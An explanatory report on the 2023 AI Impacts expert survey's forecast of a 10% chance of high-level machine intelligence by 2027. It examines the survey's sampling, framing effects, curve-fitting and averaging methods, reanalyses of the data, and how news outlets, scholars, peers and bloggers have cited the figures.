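# The 2023 AI researcher survey's forecast of a 10% chance of high-level machine intelligence by 2027, and how it has been used

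## What did the 2023 survey ask, and who answered?

In October 2023, AI Impacts, a research project based in Berkeley, California, asked published AI researchers when machines would be able to do every kind of work better than people. The pooled answers gave a 10% chance that this would be possible by 2027 and a 50% chance by 2047.

Both figures come from the Expert Survey on Progress in AI (ESPAI). Katja Grace, who leads AI Impacts, first ran the survey in 2016. AI Impacts' *Advanced AI according to 1,580 researchers* lists 352 respondents for that first round, 738 for 2022 and 2,778 for 2023, and announces the results of a fourth round from 2024. The fullest account of the 2023 round is *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Grace, Sandkühler and colleagues, which the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research* (JAIR) published in October 2025.

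### Two versions of the question

AI Impacts asked the question in two ways, each to a different group. One group gave dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), the point at which "unaided machines can accomplish every task better and more cheaply than human workers". A machine that matched the best surgeon but cost more to run would not meet this demanding standard. The definition does not limit the tasks to those done at a computer, and it excludes only work in which being human is itself an advantage, such as sitting on a jury.

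Respondents were also told to think of "feasibility, not adoption". HLMI therefore arrives when machines could do all the work, even if no employer has adopted them. Mass unemployment could come years later, so a forecast of HLMI by 2027 is not a forecast of mass unemployment by then.

For the HLMI question, respondents also had to assume that human scientific activity would continue without major negative disruption. Someone who feared a large war in the 2030s had to set that fear aside. The 10% and 50% figures therefore depend on this assumption, and a forecast that allowed for such disruptions would presumably put HLMI somewhat later.

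The other group gave dates for the full automation of labor (FAOL). An occupation is fully automatable once unaided machines can do it better and more cheaply than human workers, and FAOL arrives when every occupation is fully automatable. The jury exception and the emphasis on feasibility apply here too, but the assumption about undisrupted science does not. Unlike the HLMI group, these respondents first gave dates for four particular jobs (truck driver, surgeon, retail salesperson and AI researcher), then named an occupation they expected to be among the last to be automated and dated that too. Their pooled answers gave a 10% chance of FAOL by 2037 and a 50% chance by 2116. The 50% date is almost 70 years later than the one for HLMI, and Grace and colleagues say they cannot account for the gap.

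Within each group, half the people estimated how many years it would take for the milestone to have a 10%, 50% and 90% chance of being reached (the fixed-probabilities framing). The other half estimated the chance of reaching it within set periods (the fixed-years framing), which for HLMI were 10, 20 and 40 years, according to AI Impacts' *2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2023). The published dates come from averaging both halves' forecasts.

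### Who received it, and how many replied

The survey targeted everyone who had published in 2022 at one of six venues: the machine-learning conferences NeurIPS, ICML and ICLR, the broader AI conferences AAAI and IJCAI, and the *Journal of Machine Learning Research* (JMLR). One paper was enough to qualify, and doctoral students counted the same as laboratory heads. Respondents had spent a median of five years in their area of AI.

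Grace and colleagues collected about 21,800 names and found email addresses for 20,066 of them. Messages to 1,607 addresses bounced, which left 18,459 working addresses. They received 2,778 responses, a rate of 15%. They counted anyone who answered at least one question as a respondent, and 95% of those who started reached the end. Another 492 people opened the survey but answered no questions.

In a pilot, AI Impacts offered one random group of about 1,000 researchers $50, or an equivalent gift to charity, and offered a second group of the same size nothing. The group offered payment replied at a substantially higher rate, so the team extended the offer to everyone. The survey took a median of about 16 minutes, which makes $50 a fair inducement even for a busy person. The invitations deliberately gave the topic only as the future of AI progress, but they included some of the authors' names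 and affiliations and links to earlier rounds, so recipients could have worked out more.

To keep the survey short, AI Impacts gave most questions to a random portion of the 2,778 respondents. The HLMI dates rest on answers from 1,714 people, and the FAOL dates on answers from 774. Because these smaller groups were chosen at random, they should still resemble the whole body of respondents. The 10% chance of HLMI by 2027 comes from a curve that pools the 1,714 people's forecasts, and individual forecasts varied widely around it. It is therefore wrong to say that 2,778 researchers forecast a 10% chance of HLMI by 2027.

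### What moved between the surveys

Grace and colleagues set the 2023 results beside those of the two earlier rounds:

| | 2016 survey | 2022 survey | 2023 survey |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, 10% chance by | 2025 | 2029 | 2027 |
| HLMI, 50% chance by | 2061 | 2060 | 2047 |
| FAOL, 10% chance by | 2036 | 2050 | 2037 |
| FAOL, 50% chance by | 2138 | 2164 | 2116 |
| Answers on HLMI | 259 | 461 | 1,714 |
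| Answers on FAOL | 97 | 202 | 774 |

(The 2016 counts include answers that the later rounds would have removed as invalid.)

The best-known finding about change over time is that researchers' 50% date for HLMI moved 13 years earlier in a little over one year, from 2060 to 2047, after barely moving between 2016 and 2022. The 10% date moved only two years earlier, from 2029 to 2027, and is still later than the 2025 date from the 2016 survey. The 10% dates from all three surveys fall between 2025 and 2029, and the time from the survey to that date fell from nine years in 2016 to seven in 2022 and four in 2023.

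The 13-year change is too large to be a sampling accident. Grace and colleagues compared the 2022 and 2023 answers from people given the fixed-probabilities framing, using Yuen's test, which sets aside the most extreme values before comparing averages. The 50% answers for HLMI were about 12.5 years earlier in 2023, with a confidence interval from 7.6 to 17.4 years. They report tests only on the 50% answers. The two-year move in the 10% date is much harder to draw conclusions from. AI Impacts' *2022 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* (2022) originally gave the 50% date as 2059, and small changes to the code and data cleaning moved it to 2060.

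A real difference between the 2022 and 2023 answers could still come from surveying different people. In 2022 AI Impacts wrote to about 4,271 authors from NeurIPS and ICML only, and 17% replied. In 2023 it added four venues, including AAAI and IJCAI. If authors from either of those expected HLMI sooner, the forecast date would have moved earlier without anyone changing their mind.

*Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI* (Grace, Stewart and colleagues, 2024), the preprint of the later journal article, reported that the NeurIPS and ICML authors in the 2023 sample held very similar views to the full sample "where we checked". In the journal version, the 50% date for HLMI differed by about a quarter of a year between respondents who had published at NeurIPS or ICML and those who had not, so the added venues cannot explain the 13-year shift in that date. For FAOL the difference was larger,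 at about 6.3 years, but still small beside the 48-year shift.

AI Impacts also changed the order and flow of the questions, and the share of respondents who finished rose from 73% to 95%. But the definition of HLMI stayed the same, and reordering the questions seems unlikely to have moved the forecast date by more than a decade. The simplest explanation is that researchers changed their minds during the fourteen months between surveys, when OpenAI released ChatGPT and GPT-4.

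### The 85% who did not reply

Comparing venues cannot reveal participation bias, which occurs when the people who answer a survey think differently from those who do not. About 15,700 researchers with working addresses did not answer, and their views on HLMI are unknown.

A few of the researchers invited have said publicly why they did not take part or regretted doing so. Scientific American's *AI Survey Exaggerates Apocalyptic Risks* quotes Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, who read the questions and declined because he thought many were written from the perspective of people who fear an AI catastrophe. Margaret Mitchell, chief ethics scientist at the company Hugging Face, ignored the invitation, as she does most requests for work from strangers. She suspected that the survey would attract junior people who get less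 email, and she objected that AI Impacts had left out the main conferences on AI ethics. Tim van Erven of the University of Amsterdam took part and regretted it because he found the questions about human extinction vague and speculative.

Most of this criticism concerns the extinction questions, which are a separate part of the survey. Dietterich, for instance, disliked having to assume that HLMI will one day exist, an assumption made in the questions about its consequences. Respondents could write "never" in answer to the timing questions, and some did.

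Grace answered the critics in October 2025, in AI Impacts' *FAQ* on the survey's methods. She argues that a 15% response rate is respectable for a survey of this size, and cites an analysis of 199 online surveys that suggests a rate of around 10% when more than 20,000 people are invited. This is a fair point, but a survey with a normal response rate can still be biased.

Her stronger arguments are about who was motivated to take part, and most of them defend the extinction results. The invitation did not mention risk, and hardly anyone dropped out on reaching the questions about it. Respondents who had given little or no thought to the social impacts of smarter-than-human machines put the median chance of extinction or similar disempowerment at 5%, the same as the whole sample. This is a good check, because people who have barely considered a subject are unlikely to have joined the survey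 to campaign about it. But AI Impacts offers no matching breakdown of HLMI dates, so the sample's timelines could be unrepresentative even if its views on extinction are not.

The evidence on timelines is thinner and comes mainly from Grace and colleagues' comparison of public information on 369 respondents and 589 non-respondents. People working in industry were 61% as common among respondents as among non-respondents, and women 66% as common. Authors with at least 1,000 citations were 69% as likely to reply as the average invitee, so Mitchell was right that senior researchers were under-represented. This may not have affected the dates, since neither citation count nor time in the field had a significant effect on HLMI forecasts. However, the groups in those two comparisons had between 36 and 65 members each, so a modest difference could have gone unnoticed.

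Response rates and forecasts both differed by region. Respondents who had done their undergraduate studies in Asia expected HLMI 11 years earlier than the rest, and people from Asia were 84% as likely as the average invitee to reply. AI Impacts concludes that an unbiased survey would have produced earlier dates, whereas one would expect later dates if enthusiasts for rapid AI progress had been overrepresented. AI Impacts is right about the direction, but the effect is small. Those who studied in Asia made up 624 of the 1,609 people in the regional comparison, or 39%. At an average response rate their share would have been about 46%, which by a rough estimate would bring the 50% date forward by less than a year. The two groups may not match exactly, because the journal article applies the 84% to people in Asia and the *FAQ* applies it to people who studied there.

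Only 7.6% of respondents said they had thought "a great deal" about when HLMI or something like it would arrive. Committed forecasters, whatever their view, are therefore unlikely to dominate the result, and most of the dates came from people without a special interest in the question.

### Authorship and funding

AI Impacts designed and ran the survey, and wrote up the results with co-authors at the universities of Bonn and Oxford. The preprint lists Open Philanthropy as the only funder, and the journal article adds the Survival and Flourishing Fund. Open Philanthropy has close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to direct money where it does the most good and considers advanced AI one of the gravest threats to humanity. Some researchers told Scientific American that this background may have influenced the choice of questions.

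Grace replies that money for such work has been easy to find, so there is little reason to please any one donor, and that much of the survey's budget went to paying respondents to reduce bias. Readers have to take her word on the motives, but they can check the procedure. The team registered its analysis plan in advance, and the article passed peer review at JAIR with the same headline dates as the preprint. The anonymized answers are public, so anyone can recalculate the 2027 figure.

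## How was "10% by 2027" calculated, and how much depends on the method?

Each respondent gave three pairs of a year and a probability for HLMI, but AI Impacts did not ask anyone for the chance of HLMI by 2027. Grace and colleagues fitted a smooth curve to each person's three answers and then averaged the curves. The average curve reaches 10% in 2027, four years after the survey, and 50% in 2047, 24 years after it.

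### Fitting a curve to each person's answers

People in the fixed-probabilities framing gave years and people in the fixed-years framing gave probabilities, so their answers cannot be averaged directly. A cumulative distribution puts both kinds of answer into the same form by giving a probability for every year.

Before fitting, the team removed answers that made no sense, such as those in which the probability fell as time went on. When someone answered "never", they entered 100 million years. They then fitted a gamma distribution to each remaining set of three answers. Gamma curves start at zero on the day of the survey and climb towards 100%. Two numbers determine each curve: the shape k, which sets how slowly it gets going, and the scale θ, which stretches it over a longer or shorter time. The probability of HLMI within t years is

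F(t) = (1/Γ(k)) × ∫ u^(k−1) e^(−u) du, with u running from 0 to t/θ,

where Γ(k) is a constant that makes the curve level off at 100%. For a person who gave probabilities p₁, p₂ and p₃ for the years t₁, t₂ and t₃, the software looks for the k and θ that make the total squared error as small as possible:

(p₁ − F(t₁))² + (p₂ − F(t₂))² + (p₃ − F(t₃))²

Suppose a respondent gives a 10% chance of HLMI within 5 years, 50% within 20 and 90% within 50. A gamma curve with shape 1.5 and scale 16.9 gives 10.2%, 50.0% and 88.4% for those years. Raising the shape to 1.6 and lowering the scale to 15.6 gives 9.3%, 50.0% and 89.3%. The second curve is slightly further off at 5 years but closer at 50, and its total squared error is less than half as large, so it is the better least-squares fit. The respondent gave no probability for 2027, four years away, but the first curve implies about 7.5% and the second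 about 7%.

The fixed-years group's answers gave even less information about 2027, because the earliest date they were asked about was ten years away. If someone answered 10% for 10 years, 30% for 20 and 50% for 40, their fitted curve would give roughly 4% after four years. That 4% depends heavily on the assumption that a gamma curve describes the person's beliefs about the first decade.

*How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) examines how well this step works. The fitted curve has two parameters, so it can pass through any two of a person's three points but usually not all three. When it can't, least squares tends to match two points and badly miss the third, which is always the 10% or the 90% point. For example, one respondent thought a milestone 90% likely within 150 years, but the fitted curve gave 99.98%. Adamczewski estimates that more than 15%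 of the fits are extremely poor.

He tried two remedies. He replaced squared error with log loss, which penalizes errors near 0% and 100% more heavily, and he replaced the gamma family with flexible curves of his own design, which pass through all three points exactly. Neither changed the average curve much, perhaps because most of the original fits were acceptable, though he says he does not fully understand why the effect is so small. He gives no separate result for the 10% date. A shift of a year or two would matter much more for a forecast of 2027 than for one of 2047.

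### Averaging the curves

In the second step, Grace and colleagues took the mean of everyone's probabilities at each year:

average chance by year t = (F₁(t) + F₂(t) + … + Fₙ(t)) / n

A few high answers can raise the mean well above the typical answer. Suppose ten respondents put the chance of HLMI by 2027 at 50%, 25%, 10%, 5%, 5%, 2%, 1%, 1%, 0.5% and 0.5%. Their mean is 10%. Their median, halfway between the fifth and sixth answers, is 3.5%, and seven of the ten think the chance is 5% or less.

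The real answers are skewed in the same direction. When AI Impacts asked the fixed-years group for the chance of HLMI within ten years, the mean answer was 18.3% and the median was 10%. So "researchers give a 10% chance by 2027" fairly describes the average probability, but the typical researcher would not necessarily have said 10%.

Averaging the years instead of the probabilities would let a few extreme answers dominate the result. In the fixed-probabilities group, the mean number of years until a 90% chance of HLMI was about 457,000, because a handful of people wrote "never" and the team entered 100 million years for each of them. When Grace and colleagues average probabilities, each of these people adds a value near zero at every date. The team found that the exact number entered for "never" made no difference.

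### Asking for years or for probabilities

The two framings ask about the same event, so they should produce the same forecast. They do not. Adamczewski tabulates the raw HLMI answers:

| Question | 15th percentile | Median | 85th percentile |
|---|---|---|---|
| Years until a 10% chance | 2 | 5 | 20 |
| Years until a 50% chance | 7 | 20 | 50 |
| Years until a 90% chance | 15 | 50 | 100 |
| Chance within 10 years | 0% | 10% | 50% |
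| Chance within 20 years | 4% | 30% | 75% |
| Chance within 40 years | 10% | 50% | 95% |

The median respondent in the fixed-probabilities group expected a 10% chance after 5 years, while the median answer in the fixed-years group was 10% for 10 years. The median reached 50% at 20 years in the fixed-probabilities group and at 40 years in the fixed-years group. AI Impacts assigned people to the groups at random, so a difference this large must come from how it asked the question.

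The averaged curves differ by a similar factor. The fixed-probabilities group's curve reaches 50% after 17 years, in 2040, and the fixed-years group's curve reaches it after 34 years, in 2057. The published date of 2047 lies between them because Grace and colleagues weighted the two framings equally, which is reasonable given that they say they do not know which is more accurate. But if they had used only one framing, the survey's best-known date would have been seven years earlier or ten years later.

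The framing effect cannot explain why the forecast moved so much between 2022 and 2023, because both surveys used both framings. Even the longer of the two 2023 forecasts, 34 years, was shorter than the combined 2022 forecast of 37 years.

### Asking about tasks or occupations

The forecasts for HLMI and FAOL differ even more, although the two milestones should nearly coincide. In 2023, the 10% date for FAOL was ten years later than the one for HLMI (2037 against 2027), and in all three surveys the 50% date was more than sixty years later. An occupation is a complex task or a collection of tasks, so machines that could do every task better and more cheaply than people could presumably do every occupation too, and FAOL should arrive no later than HLMI.

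The raw answers for HLMI and FAOL are even further apart at the early end. The median respondent expected a 10% chance of HLMI after 5 years and of FAOL after 40 years. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance of FAOL was 0% within 10 years, 2% within 20 and 10% within 50.

Grace and colleagues suggest several explanations without choosing between them. The FAOL group, who did not have to assume that science would continue without disruption, may have allowed for wars or other setbacks. But this can hardly account for the whole gap. In the fixed-years framing, the median chance within 20 years was 30% for HLMI and 2% for FAOL. For disruption alone to explain that difference, a typical respondent would have to think a serious disruption more than 90% likely.

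The order of the questions is a more promising explanation. Just before the FAOL group answered the question about FAOL itself, they named an occupation that would be among the last to be automated. They therefore had a hard case in mind, and FAOL by definition requires even the hardest occupation to be automatable. The HLMI group was not prompted to think about the most difficult task. If question order is the reason, the FAOL answers may be the more carefully considered ones.

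Testing the questions on people led the team to two further possible explanations. Respondents may have thought of physical work when they read "occupations" but not when they read "tasks", or they may have taken FAOL to mean that employers have adopted the machines, despite the instruction to consider only feasibility. In the second case, the later dates would partly be forecasts of adoption.

The survey contains one indirect check on these forecasts. AI Impacts also asked people how much of the distance to human-level performance their own area of AI had covered since they joined it. At a constant rate of progress, the median answer implied human-level performance in that area after 19 years, which is close to the 24 years for HLMI and far from the 93 years for FAOL. Grace and colleagues call this a very rough estimate. It only weakly supports the earlier date, because HLMI and FAOL both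 require every area to reach human level, and the slowest might get there long after the median one.

### Adamczewski's reanalysis

Adamczewski treats HLMI and FAOL as two wordings of one question and combines the answers. More people answered about HLMI, so he resamples the FAOL answers to give the two equal weight. He also uses his flexible curves and takes the median at each year in place of the mean. His results look quite different from the originals, which he recalculated for comparison:

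| Forecast | 20% chance by | 50% chance by | 80% chance by |
|---|---|---|---|
| HLMI, mean of gamma curves | 2031 | 2047 | 2110 |
| FAOL, mean of gamma curves | 2051 | 2110 | 2843 |
| HLMI and FAOL combined, median of flexible curves | 2048 | 2073 | 2103 |

(Grace and colleagues published 2116 as the 50% date for FAOL.)

The combined forecast reaches low probabilities later than the original HLMI forecast but reaches 80% earlier. Part of this difference comes from mixing in the FAOL answers, which delays the early dates, and the rest comes from using the median instead of the mean. On every question he charts, the median starts below the mean because most people give low probabilities to early dates while a minority give high ones. The median later rises above the mean because most people think the event is likely by then, while a minority still doubt that it will ever happen.

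Adamczewski also changes the charts to show how much respondents disagree. The charts by Grace and colleagues include a 95% confidence band, which shows the uncertainty in the average forecast and is narrow because the sample is large. A casual reader could mistake it for the range of expert opinion. Adamczewski instead shades the middle half of individual forecasts, which runs from 1% to 60% for automation by 2048. Forecasts of FAOL by 2080 and 2100 cluster near zero and near certainty, so few respondents gave a figure close to the average.

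He rates each change by its effect and by how confident he is that it is an improvement. He is very confident about showing the spread and moderately confident about combining HLMI and FAOL, and he thinks both matter a great deal. He has high confidence in the flexible curves, but their effect is minimal. Using the median instead of the mean has a large effect on the numbers, but he has very low confidence that it is an improvement.

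AI Impacts' *Reanalyzing the 2023 Expert Survey on Progress in AI* recommends his work, and he says the organization plans to use his code for later surveys.

### The 10% date under the median

Adamczewski's summary gives the 20%, 50% and 80% dates, but not the date when his combined curve reaches 10%. The guide to his open code, tadamcz's *espai*, doesn't give that date either, but anyone can use the code to switch between mean and median and redo the calculation.

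The raw answers allow a rough estimate for HLMI alone. Half of the fixed-probabilities group said the chance of HLMI would reach 10% within 5 years, and half of the fixed-years group gave at least a 10% chance of HLMI within 10 years. If the fitted curves stay close to these answers, the combined median is at most 10% after 5 years and at least 10% after 10. It would then reach 10% between 2028 and 2033, one to six years later than the published 2027.

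The same reasoning changes the FAOL date much more. The median respondent put the 10% chance at 40 years in one framing and 50 in the other, so the median curve should reach 10% between 2063 and 2073, rather than at the published date of 2037. The early end of the FAOL forecast therefore depends largely on a minority who expected full automation soon, while the HLMI date is much less sensitive to the choice of average.

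### The case for keeping the original method

Adamczewski calls the mean a reasonable option, but he chose the median because it gives the same curve whether one takes the median probability at each year or the median year at each probability.

Unlike the median, the mean equals the overall chance of HLMI by 2027 if someone picked a respondent at random and adopted that person's forecast. The mean also reflects how strongly the minority disagree. In the invented example above, raising the highest answer from 50% to 90% lifts the mean from 10% to 14% but leaves the median at 3.5%. A government deciding whether to prepare for early HLMI would have reason to care about that increase, unless it thought the minority were overconfident.

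But the mean is far less sensitive to changes in very low forecasts. In Adamczewski's example, the mean of two forecasts of 1% and 10% is 5.5%. If the lower forecast drops tenfold to 0.1%, the mean only falls to 5.05%. Some forecasting researchers prefer the geometric mean of odds, which multiplies the odds together and takes the appropriate root. In this example, it would fall from 3.2% to 1.0%. For the ten invented respondents it gives 3.6%, close to the median. However, it does not work on the survey data, because at almost any date many fitted curves are indistinguishable from 0% or 100%, and one such value can force the result to 0% or 100%. Capping the extreme values avoids this, but the result then depends heavily on the cap.

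No other average is clearly better, and sticking with the mean keeps the 2016, 2022 and 2023 results comparable. Readers lose little if they also see the median and the middle half of the answers.

Whether to combine HLMI and FAOL is harder to settle. Adamczewski argues that one headline figure will spread whatever the authors do, and that publishing two lets people pick the one they like. Most of the citations he checked gave only the HLMI figure. He also points out that Grace and colleagues already merge the fixed-years and fixed-probabilities answers, which differ by a factor of two, so they cannot object in principle to merging.

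However, those two framings concern the same event under the same conditions, while HLMI and FAOL come with different assumptions about science and follow different questions in the survey. Some respondents may also have understood FAOL as adoption, in which case combining the answers carries that misunderstanding into the headline figure. The combined 50% date of 2073 also hides the most informative result, that a change of wording moved the forecast by almost 70 years. It therefore seems better to report the two separately, provided that anyone who quotes 2027 for HLMI also quotes 2037 for FAOL.

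## How have policymakers, journalists and advocates used the figures?

Few people who have cited the HLMI dates have also given the later FAOL dates. Journalists have used the figures most, usually leading with the 50% date of 2047. Scholars and bloggers have also cited the survey, in one case to argue that advanced AI is further away than people think. Official uses of either date are hard to find.

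### News reports

Much of the coverage follows the abstract of the January 2024 preprint. One sentence in the abstract gives both dates for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI), 2027 and 2047, and begins with the condition that science continues undisrupted. It doesn't mention feasibility or cost, and the dates for full automation of labor (FAOL) appear two sentences later. AI Impacts was more careful in its blog post on the results, where it noted that HLMI and FAOL "got very different answers" and did not mention 2027 or 2047 in the text.

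The popular site BroBible quoted the abstract at length in *Largest Survey Of AI Researchers*. The article includes the HLMI sentence with its condition, but skips the FAOL sentence and moves on to human extinction. Its readers saw the forecasts of 2027 and 2047, but not the forecasts of 2037 and 2116 that a similar question had produced.

The technology news site VentureBeat gave a much fuller account in early 2024. It reported all four dates, included the condition that science continues undisrupted, and explained that the questions were about what would be feasible. It also reported that respondents disagreed widely and that their answers depended on how a question was framed. Its headline, however, gave only the 50% chance of HLMI, which it put 20 years away. The article also misdefines FAOL as the point when "an occupation", rather than every occupation, becomes fully automatable, so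 a reader could mistake 2116 for the date when machines first take over a single job.

Early in 2024 the Washington Examiner confused two parts of the survey. Besides HLMI and FAOL, AI Impacts had asked about 39 specific tasks, such as writing a bestselling novel or wiring a new house. *AI ‘superintelligence’ would pose 5% or greater risk of extinction, researchers claim* reported a 50% chance that AI would outperform humans on "all 39 tasks by 2047". The 2047 date is for every task that people do, and the 39 tasks had separate forecasts. VentureBeat reported that respondents expected AI to take 27 years, until 2050, to solve a problem like those on the Millennium Prize list in mathematics. Taken literally, the pooled answers therefore put the date for this one task three years after the date for all tasks. The Examiner also listed house wiring among the things AI would probably manage within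 a decade, although the forecast was 17 years.

TIME is the only outlet that based its account on the 2027 date alone. In *Katja Grace*, a profile published that September, Pillay (2024) reported a 10% chance that machines could outperform humans "in almost every task by 2027", and added that this was a decade earlier than in the previous survey. The 50% date had moved by more than a decade, but the 10% date had moved by only two years, from 2029 to 2027. The error implies that researchers in 2022 had put the 10% date at about 2037, which makes the near-term forecast look far more volatile than it was.

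The preprint's abstract does not support this reading, since it applies the 13 years to "the latter estimate". Grace and colleagues worded the journal version's abstract more loosely, giving the two dates and then, after a dash, "13 years earlier". A reader could easily apply that to both dates.

Pillay also wrote of AI that might "replace every working individual", which turns a forecast of what machines could do into one of what employers will do with them. But he kept the condition about science and mentioned that views varied widely. He concluded that researchers "all agree" on the need to prioritize AI safety research, though according to AI Impacts, 70% of respondents wanted such research to have a higher priority than it had.

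A less important error was that neither Pillay nor VentureBeat said the HLMI dates come from a random subset of the respondents. Readers would naturally have assumed the dates came from everyone who took part.

A second round of coverage followed when the journal article came out in October 2025. PYMNTS, which covers the payments industry, presented both HLMI dates as news in *AI Experts Predict Human-Level Intelligence Could Arrive by 2047*, although the answers were two years old and AI Impacts had since run another survey. PYMNTS kept the points about cost and feasibility, but it used a heading that described human-level AI as coming "decades earlier than expected", while the shift it reported was 13 years.

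### Scholarly citations

Adamczewski made the only count of how scholars cite the figures. In 2024 he looked at the first 20 articles that Google Scholar listed as citing the preprint. Seven gave a date for HLMI or FAOL, of which six gave a date only for HLMI and one gave dates for both.

Seven articles is a very small sample. Even if they had been chosen at random, the true share of such articles that give only HLMI could be anywhere from about 42% to nearly 100%. They were not chosen at random, because Google Scholar decides the order of its results. Two of the 20 have almost the same title and look like versions of one paper. Still, the count fits the news coverage, and a larger count is unlikely to show FAOL in the lead.

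Adamczewski's list of titles suggests who finds the HLMI dates useful. Of the six articles that give the HLMI dates alone, three are about catastrophic or existential risk, and two of those approach it through economics. The other three concern law, people's willingness to use AI to improve themselves, and the beliefs implicit in language models. Another article on the list, about how well the US federal government could respond to AI-related security threats, cites the survey without giving any numbers. His table doesn't separate 2027 from 2047, so it can't show which date scholars prefer.

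*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026), a more recent example, reviews forecasting methods and their use in strategy. It cites the 2047 date and the 13-year shift. Unlike most users of the survey, it also reports the 69-year gap between HLMI and FAOL, as evidence that answers depend on framing. However, it misdefines HLMI as AI that can "carry out most human professions at least as well as a typical human", which is the wording of an older survey by Vincent Müller and Nick Bostrom that the review also cites.

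The mistake weakens the review's point. Matching a typical person in most professions is far easier than doing every task better and more cheaply than anyone, so the wrong definition makes a long gap before full automation look reasonable. The gap is evidence of a framing effect only because the two actual definitions are so similar.

### Officials and legislators

Officials have had several obvious occasions to cite the survey's dates. One was the *International Scientific Report on the Safety of Advanced AI (Interim Report)* (2024), which followed the AI Safety Summit that Britain hosted in 2023. Its chapter on future capabilities gives no survey date and describes experts as divided over whether progress will be slow, rapid or extremely rapid. Its discussion of the labor market mentions AI that could match human experts at almost any cognitive task, again without a date, and notes that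 economists have done little research on that possibility. On the risk of losing control of AI, the *Interim Report* accepts expert opinion as a guide where research is lacking, but not as a substitute for research.

The UK House of Lords Library prepared a briefing for a debate on 8 January 2026 about keeping advanced AI safe and controllable. The briefing cites no survey forecast and reports only that experts disagree about "when, if ever" loss of control will become a significant risk.

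Members of the House of Lords have been more willing to name years, though without citing a survey. Lord Ranger of Northwood told the House on 3 February that "most experts" predict artificial general intelligence between 2040 and 2045, "if at all", according to Hansard (2026), the official record of debates. He contrasted this with the immediate needs of small British AI companies and asked what the government was doing for them. His range matches none of the survey's headline dates. A minister told peers that "some experts" believed AI could exceed human capabilities by 2030, according to a transcript from Westminster Brief.

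The minister gave a single year and Lord Ranger a short range, each in support of a different priority, and neither told the House how likely those dates were. Peers who heard both might have thought that experts were split into two camps. The survey's HLMI curve would have helped correct that impression. It gives a chance of about 20% by 2031 and 50% by 2047, so someone can take 2030 seriously and still think a date in the 2040s more likely.

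### Bloggers, and the case against urgency

People who write about AI risk have also used the survey, though not always to argue that time is short. In *AI Impacts Survey*, the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz quoted the abstract, including both HLMI dates and the condition that science continues undisrupted, under the heading "A Very Large Survey Full of Contradictions".

In January 2025, Vasco Grilo used the survey to argue against short timelines in an Effective Altruism Forum post, *Experts' AI timelines are longer than you have been told?* (Grilo, 2025). The post quoted Adamczewski's combined forecast of a 20% chance of full automation by 2048 and an 80% chance by 2103. It kept the emphasis on feasibility and gave the wide range of individual answers, but did not mention the survey's assumption that science would continue undisrupted.

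Grilo then offered to bet $10,000 at even odds that superintelligent AI, as defined on the forecasting site Metaculus, would not arrive by the end of 2028. The offer was for people who thought its arrival by then was at least 50% likely. Even someone who accepted the original HLMI forecast rather than Adamczewski's later dates should decline, because with a 10% chance of winning they would expect to lose $8,000. The original survey is therefore evidence against the shortest timelines.

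Grilo suspected that people were refusing the bet because they did not really believe in short timelines. A commenter, Pivocajs, offered the better explanation that many people who expect superintelligence soon also expect it to be disastrous, so they would get their winnings just when money had stopped being useful to them. Another commenter, Dillon Grannis, pointed out that at least a quarter of the experts were certain of full automation by 2103, and said this cast doubt on their expertise. Grilo agreed that they were overconfident, even though the post relies on their authority.

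Adamczewski urges people not to reduce the survey to the year with a 50% chance. For the shortest possible summary, he suggests saying that full automation is "most likely to become feasible between 2048 and 2103". This range is better than a single year, but it leaves out the 20% chance that his own combined forecast gives to the years before 2048, which matters most to anyone deciding whether to prepare early.

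### Does a 10% chance justify preparing now?

The case for preparing early holds even if HLMI is unlikely to arrive soon. If machines could do all work better and more cheaply than people, the effects on wages, public finances and security would be enormous. Governments prepare slowly for changes of that size, so one that waits until HLMI is probable may have too little time left. For example, the Labour Party promised binding rules for the most powerful AI models in its 2024 manifesto, but it had still not published a bill by January 2026, according to the House of Lords Library.

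The Centre for Future Generations' *Beyond the AI Hype*, written for European Union policymakers, argues that AI could transform society within years, which makes current policy decisions unusually important. It bases this conclusion on "dramatically shortened expert timelines", fast technical progress and heavy investment. The United Nations' *Preliminary Report of the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI* (2026) says that by the time policymakers have the evidence they need, it may be too late to act on it.

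The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) also warns that acting too early can entrench measures that don't work. Critics of the survey can add that its estimate is too unstable to support a deadline. The 10% date depends on both how the question is worded and which average is used. Adamczewski allows that a purist might call expert opinion on the question "undefined or unstable". *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* also objects that nobody has a track record of predicting this particular event, so there is no way to tell how well calibrated the experts are.

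A simple calculation shows how much this instability matters. Suppose that some preparation costs C, prevents a loss of B if the milestone arrives within ten years, and is useless otherwise. With a probability p of arrival in that time, it is worth paying for when

p × B > C, or equivalently B/C > 1/p.

In the fixed-years framing, the mean chance within ten years was 18.3% for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) and 6.0% for full automation of labor (FAOL). To be worth its cost, the preparation must therefore prevent a loss at least 5.5 times that cost on the first figure, and about 17 times on the second. The medians were 10% and 0%. The median of 0% means only that at least half of the respondents entered zero. Treating it as the true probability would rule out any preparation, but few governments would plan on the assumption that those respondents were certainly right.

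So the objection holds against some proposals but not others. Training staff to test new models, or planning for a sudden fall in employment, costs little compared with the harm it might prevent, and would easily be justified at either 5.5 or 17. Much of this work would also be useful if HLMI came in 2040, which makes it even easier to justify. But rebuilding the tax system by the end of 2027 because wages might disappear would be very expensive, and the case for it would depend on a date that moves by ten years when the question changes from tasks to occupations.

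Jim Buhler, another commenter on Grilo's post, reached a similar conclusion from the opposite starting point. He asked whether someone who believes in long timelines, but not very firmly, should favor projects that also do well if timelines turn out to be short. On this view, instability is a reason for some early preparation, because the true date could be earlier than the estimate as well as later.

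Governments can also make rules without settling on a date. Lord Hunt of Kings Heath gave an example on 29 January, when he opened a debate on a moratorium on superintelligent AI (Hansard, 2026). Baroness Warnock's committee on human fertilization proposed a 14-day limit on embryo research when scientists could keep embryos alive for only two days, and Parliament did not need a forecast of when they would reach 14. However, the comparison supports early thinking better than it supports a moratorium. Warnock's limit barely restricted researchers when she proposed it, whereas a halt to the development of superintelligent AI would impose large costs on companies already working towards it.

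## How do the forecasts compare with what had happened by late 2026?

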